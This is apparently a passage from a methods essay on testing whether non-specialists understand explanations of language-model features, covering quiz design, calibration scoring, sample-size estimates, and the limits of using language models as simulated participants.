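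The experimenter finds the right answers for the predictions and near misses by running the model. The text about markets shares "scored", "win" and "points" with a match report, so it should help identify readers who rely only on shared words. Another near miss could describe a goalkeeper's childhood, which is about sport but contains no statistics.

A test needs the third kind of question because people often do not notice when an explanation leaves something out. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. When an explanation did not contain information that participants wanted, they often made assumptions about how it worked and inferred an answer. For instance, some used a chart of how the prediction changes with one attribute to judge how important that attribute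 was.

Giving people more explanations did not reliably stop them from drawing unsupported conclusions. But in an online study with 316 people, a chatbot helped participants recognise such conclusions when it pointed out what the current explanation could not show and then supplied one that could. An experimenter could therefore add a fifth group whose plain explanation ends with "This explanation does not show whether the model needs this part to recognise sport."

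People tend to expect quiz questions to have definite answers, so the test should include a practice question whose right answer is "the explanation does not say". The experimenter should also mix in statements that the explanation confirms or contradicts. The group with no explanation has to skip questions with this option, because "does not say" would always be right for them.

The small decision is a simple form of the survey's identification task. A bonus for choosing correctly would give people some reason to care, but only a trial with working editors would be an application-level test.

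Questions should not use words that only one group has read, as question K7 in the *PatchLens* trial did. A pilot in which participants see no explanation can identify questions that are too easy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers with and without the reasons it wrote for an earlier answer. When the new question differed only in a quantifier, such as "some" in place of "all", people were right 82% of the time without the reasons, which left little room for improvement. When it changed an assumption behind the original question, they were right 36% of the time, worse than guessing.

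### A false explanation or a misunderstood one

A participant can wrongly predict what a model will do because they misread a true explanation or because they understood a false one. To separate the two, the experimenter can score each prediction against both what the model did and what the explanation implies. Several specialists who have not seen the model's results decide what the explanation implies for each text, and the experimenter drops any text on which they disagree.

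Let *c* be the share of answers that match what the explanation implies, which measures comprehension. Let *f* be the share of texts for which the explanation implies the right answer, which the experimenter can calculate without any readers. If each question has two options and people misread the explanation equally often on all texts, then

share of correct predictions = *c* × *f* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *f*)

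The second term covers people who misread a false explanation and so get the right answer by accident. People predict correctly 74% of the time if *c* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.8, and also if *c* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.9. The researchers mainly need a more accurate label in the first case and clearer wording in the second, but they can't distinguish the two cases from prediction scores alone.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately made some explanations partly false. They asked 200 people, with and without technical backgrounds, to predict how a simulated AI would classify line graphs. Highlighting showed which part of each graph the AI had supposedly used, and it overlapped the true part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted less accurately at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive.

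Even when the highlighting was fully correct, only some participants predicted much better than chance. The rest had a true explanation but failed to use it. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

A good test should end by asking people to say in their own words what the part of the model being explained responds to. Markers who do not know which version each person read can then compare these descriptions with the label. Agreement among readers is also worth reporting, but it does not show that they are right, because they may all misread a label in the same way.

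### Scoring confidence

After each two-choice answer, participants state the chance that they are right, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Percentages are better than a five-point scale because the experimenter can compare them directly with accuracy. *PatchLens* converted self-ratings from a five-point scale to percentages and found that its users' ratings averaged 4.8 percentage points above their accuracy, while the other group's averaged 10.5 below. As the paper acknowledges, a rating of 3 out of 5 does not mean that someone expects to be right half the time, so these figures do not show that either group was over- or underconfident.

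Suppose a group gives 20 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 3 | 75% | −25 points |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 60% | +10 points |
| 90% | 6 | 3 | 50% | +40 points |

Average confidence is 72% and 12 of the 20 answers are right, so the group is overconfident by 12 points. This figure is too kind, because underconfidence in the first row cancels some of the overconfidence in the others. Calibration error ignores the signs and weights each row by its number of answers:

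calibration error = (4 × 25 + 10 × 10 + 6 × 40) / 20 = 22 points

Comparing confidence on right and wrong answers is also useful. Here people were 70% confident on average when they were right and 75% when they were wrong, so their confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to trust. A real analysis would need hundreds of answers per group, since a row with four answers is very weak evidence.

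In Hong and Roth's study, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 when people could read the model's reasons, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The 14 additional right answers out of 700 could easily be chance. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings were related to their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. If the same is true of feature labels, confidence will be least informative when a label is partly wrong.

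### How many people

The usual formula for comparing two groups of equal size is

*n* per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's total scores, and δ is the smallest difference in average score that the experimenter wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

*PatchLens* does not state the standard deviation behind its trial's smallest detectable difference, 2.20 questions, but the same formula, adapted to groups of 32 and 29, gives an estimate:

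σ = 2.20 / [2.8 × √(1/32 + 1/29)] ≈ 3.06 questions

The paper's figures for the reliability of the quiz imply almost the same value, 3.10. To detect the gap of 1.22 questions that the trial observed, a new experiment would need

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × 3.06² / 1.22² ≈ 99 people per group

Four groups would need 396 people in total if the new quiz had the same length and spread of scores. The PatchLens developers analysed 61 of 70 approved submissions, so the experimenter would have to recruit about 455 people to allow for similar losses. At the PatchLens trial's rate of $12 for about an hour, this would cost roughly $5,500 before the recruitment website's fees.

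An experimenter should decide what difference would matter in practice, because the gap of 1.22 is only an uncertain estimate from an earlier trial of different materials. Detecting half that gap would require almost 400 people per group, since *n* is inversely proportional to the square of δ. Testing three planned comparisons also requires a stricter significance threshold. The simplest correction replaces 1.96 with 2.39, which raises the number of people per group from 99 to about 132.

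A crossover design can reduce the number of participants needed. *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) tested how much 30 science and engineering undergraduates learned from news articles, abstracts and social media posts about research. Each student read all three formats, but on different topics, so differences in ability between students largely cancelled out. In a test of explanations, each person could read the plain version for some features and the technical version for others, though the plain explanations might teach people the jargon. It is better to give the shuffled explanations to a separate group, because anyone who notices that one makes no sense may distrust the rest.

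### Recruiting people and testing them again

The *PatchLens* trial paid $12 to people who took part and $0.14 to people it screened out. This gave people a strong reason to change their answers about their background, and four of them did. It would be safer to ask about background in a separate paid survey that does not reveal which answers qualify. The trial also required participants to be interested in AI, which an experimenter should not do if the explanation is meant for the general public.

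Participants should show that they understand the instructions before the experimenter assigns them to groups, as Baer and colleagues required. People who fail then leave before reading any explanation, so removing them cannot make the groups differ. A group of interpretability researchers could also read the technical version. If they score poorly too, lack of training is not the main reason non-specialists do.

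The explanation should stay on the screen during the first test, which is meant to measure comprehension, not memory. A second test a week later could ask new questions about the same features without showing the explanation. Memory matters little for a dashboard that people can consult at any time, but a juror or journalist has to remember what a specialist said. Half of each group should get each set of questions first, so that lower scores on a harder second set are not mistaken for forgetting. The experimenter should also report how many people return from each group, because those who found the explanation confusing may be less likely to come back.

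### Checking a cheaper measure against people

Researchers could run the human test once, on a sample of explanations, and use the results to validate a proxy metric, since recruiting 400 people for every new label is impractical. The sample might contain 40 explanations, many of them similar in quality, because even a crude metric can distinguish very good explanations from very bad ones.

The researchers can split the readers into two random halves, measure how well the halves' scores agree, and use that as a benchmark for the correlation between human and proxy scores. Even with 40 explanations, the estimate of that correlation is rough: a value of 0.6 has a 95% interval of about 0.35 to 0.77. The researchers should repeat the check on explanations they did not use to choose or adjust the proxy. The proxy should also give low scores to shuffled explanations and higher scores to plain wording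 wherever people do better with it.

A proxy that works for one task may fail for another. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table recording how well people perform each real task with each explanation method. Patterns in the table could suggest which proxies predict success on which tasks. They admit the table would be expensive to build, because every entry requires a test in a real application.

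### Language models as lay readers

A language model could play a lay reader and take the quiz as a proxy for human participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested this idea by adapting five published studies of explanations, none of them about language-model internals. It had 14 models take the participants' place and compared how the models and the people ranked the explanations. The average rank correlation was 0.65, and it was positive overall for every model.

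This is encouraging, but three of the five studies ranked only three conditions. A random ordering of three items has a correlation of at least 0.5 with the true order half the time. For the study in which people used explanations to improve a medical model, two of the strongest models had correlations of −0.5.

Kenny and colleagues explain when a simulated reader will rank two explanations correctly despite getting both scores wrong. It is enough that

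|error on A − error on B| < |people's score on A − people's score on B|

If a model overestimates people's scores on two versions of an explanation by about the same amount, it still ranks the versions correctly. Its errors are unlikely to be that similar when the versions differ only in jargon, because a language model already knows the jargon. Suppose people score 60% with the technical version and 68% with the plain one, while the model scores 93% and 92%. The model overestimates the first score by 33 points and the second by only 24, so it ranks the versions in the wrong order. Simulated readers are therefore least suited to comparing plain and technical wording, the comparison that matters most for non-specialists. Kenny and colleagues also advise caution with text-classification tasks, because models often do well on them without any explanation.

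Telling a model to act like a layperson does not make it answer like one. When Soós and colleagues asked a model to answer as a student would, its estimate of how many students would get a question right was off by 61 percentage points on average, and it never chose "I do not know". They got better results by giving the model a mixture of student profiles, having it answer from short notes instead of the full text, and having it give a probability for each option. Its overall mix of right, wrong and "I do not know" answers then closely matched the students'. But its estimates for individual questions were still off by 33 points on average, and its estimates of how much people learned correlated only weakly (0.26) with the real gains.

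Models also have trouble judging what people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 20 models to estimate the difficulty of exam questions that real students had taken. Their estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the true difficulty. Asking the models to imagine weaker or stronger students had inconsistent effects, and the models had difficulty suppressing their own knowledge. These models are now at least a year old, but the larger and newer ones were not reliably better than the others.

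The study by Hong and Roth shows how misleading it could be to test explanations on a model instead of people. Reading GPT-4's reasons raised people's accuracy by two percentage points. Across all the explanations tested, reading them raised the accuracy of the weaker of two model judges by about 30 points and that of the stronger by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the model judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

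The wider literature on simulated participants is mixed too. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) used a task in which people rate the accuracy of news headlines. Some models reproduced the direction of the human results, while others exaggerated or distorted their size. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A simulated trial could therefore easily show a benefit from plain wording that does not exist in people.

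Hullman and colleagues accept simulation for trying out designs, but for firm conclusions they favour combining it with human data. One method simulates the people who took the test as well as a larger number who did not:

corrected average = people's average + λ × (simulated average for the others − simulated average for the people tested)

The weight λ is larger when the simulation predicts people well. Suppose 99 people average 60%, their simulated versions average 85%, and 1,000 other simulated people average 83%. With λ = 0.5, the corrected average is 60 + 0.5 × (83 − 85) = 59%. The correction uses only the difference between the two simulated averages, so the simulation's 25-point overestimate does not carry over into the result.

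Adding simulated decisions to human ones has so far improved precision only slightly. In one study that Hullman and colleagues cite, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. For a group of 99 people, a similar improvement would be like adding about 13 participants.
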